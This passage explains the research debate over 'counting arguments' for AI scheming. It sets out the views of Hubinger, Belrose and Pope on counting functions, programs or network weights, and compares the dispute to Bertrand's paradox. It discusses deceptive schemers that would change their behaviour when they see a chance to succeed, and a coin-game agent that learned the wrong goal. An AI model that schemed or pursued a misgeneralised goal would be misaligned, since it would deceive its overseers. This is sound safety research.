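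Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that counting functions is never sound and that the arguments worth taking seriously count programs or weight settings. The choice matters in the earlier example with 19 inputs, where three observations leave one straight line and about 288 quintillion functions in total. Suppose we write a line as a 3-bit instruction and 9 bits for its two coefficients, and any function as a 3-bit instruction and 81 bits for its table of values. Among all strings of 100 bits, $2^{88}$ begin with the 12-bit program for the line, because the other 88 bits can be anything. Only about $2^{84}$ begin with a program for any of the tables that fit the observations. Counting programs therefore favors the line by about 16 to 1, even though it is only one of the 288 quintillion functions that fit.

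Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will generalise, so the failure of the overfitting argument doesn't discredit this way of counting. But we can't conclude from this whether schemers outnumber non-schemers. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argued that schemers are more numerous, because a program that leaves its goal unspecified is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and whatever bits happen to follow can fill in the goal. The commenter also noted that deception takes extra computation, since a deceiver must keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. A speed prior would penalise schemers for this extra computation.

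Belrose objected that Solomonoff induction is a poor guide to gradient training. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Belrose expected networks to prefer "simple" functions in some sense but would be "shocked" if that sense had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Hubinger agreed that Solomonoff induction is wrong about networks in many ways. He said he would be happy to count settings of a real network's weights instead, but that nobody understood networks well enough to do it. Belrose suggested using the Gaussian processes that approximate very wide random networks. Hubinger liked that kind of measure, so the two roughly agreed about what to count, though neither had done the count. He thought the measure would be hard to connect to something like deception.

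A later post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random chord of the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Neither "a random chord" nor "a random AI system" has a definite meaning until we say how it is chosen. In the comments, the author adds that most DNA sequences that produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would probably give it no legs, yet evolution made legs common. The author still allows that counting arguments are some evidence, but says they are weaker the less the count resembles real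 training.

Measurements of neural networks show that random weights and gradient training both favour some functions enormously over others, so counting all functions equally is the wrong way to predict what training will produce. Belrose and Pope are therefore right on one part of this dispute, that an argument for scheming fails if it depends on such a count.

Saying that networks approximate Solomonoff induction doesn't settle how likely scheming is. The closest measurements of the prior used networks with seven binary inputs, which have nothing we could call a goal. Belrose and Pope also argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. That is a reason to expect less scheming, but it is only a preference, and networks do learn sensitive functions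 when the data require them and the network can take enough steps.

A preference for simple functions can also lead to the wrong goal without any scheming. Another commenter on the same essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a system was trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead. When the coin was moved in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the system learned to collect it, even though a vast number of stranger rules would also have fitted the new training data.
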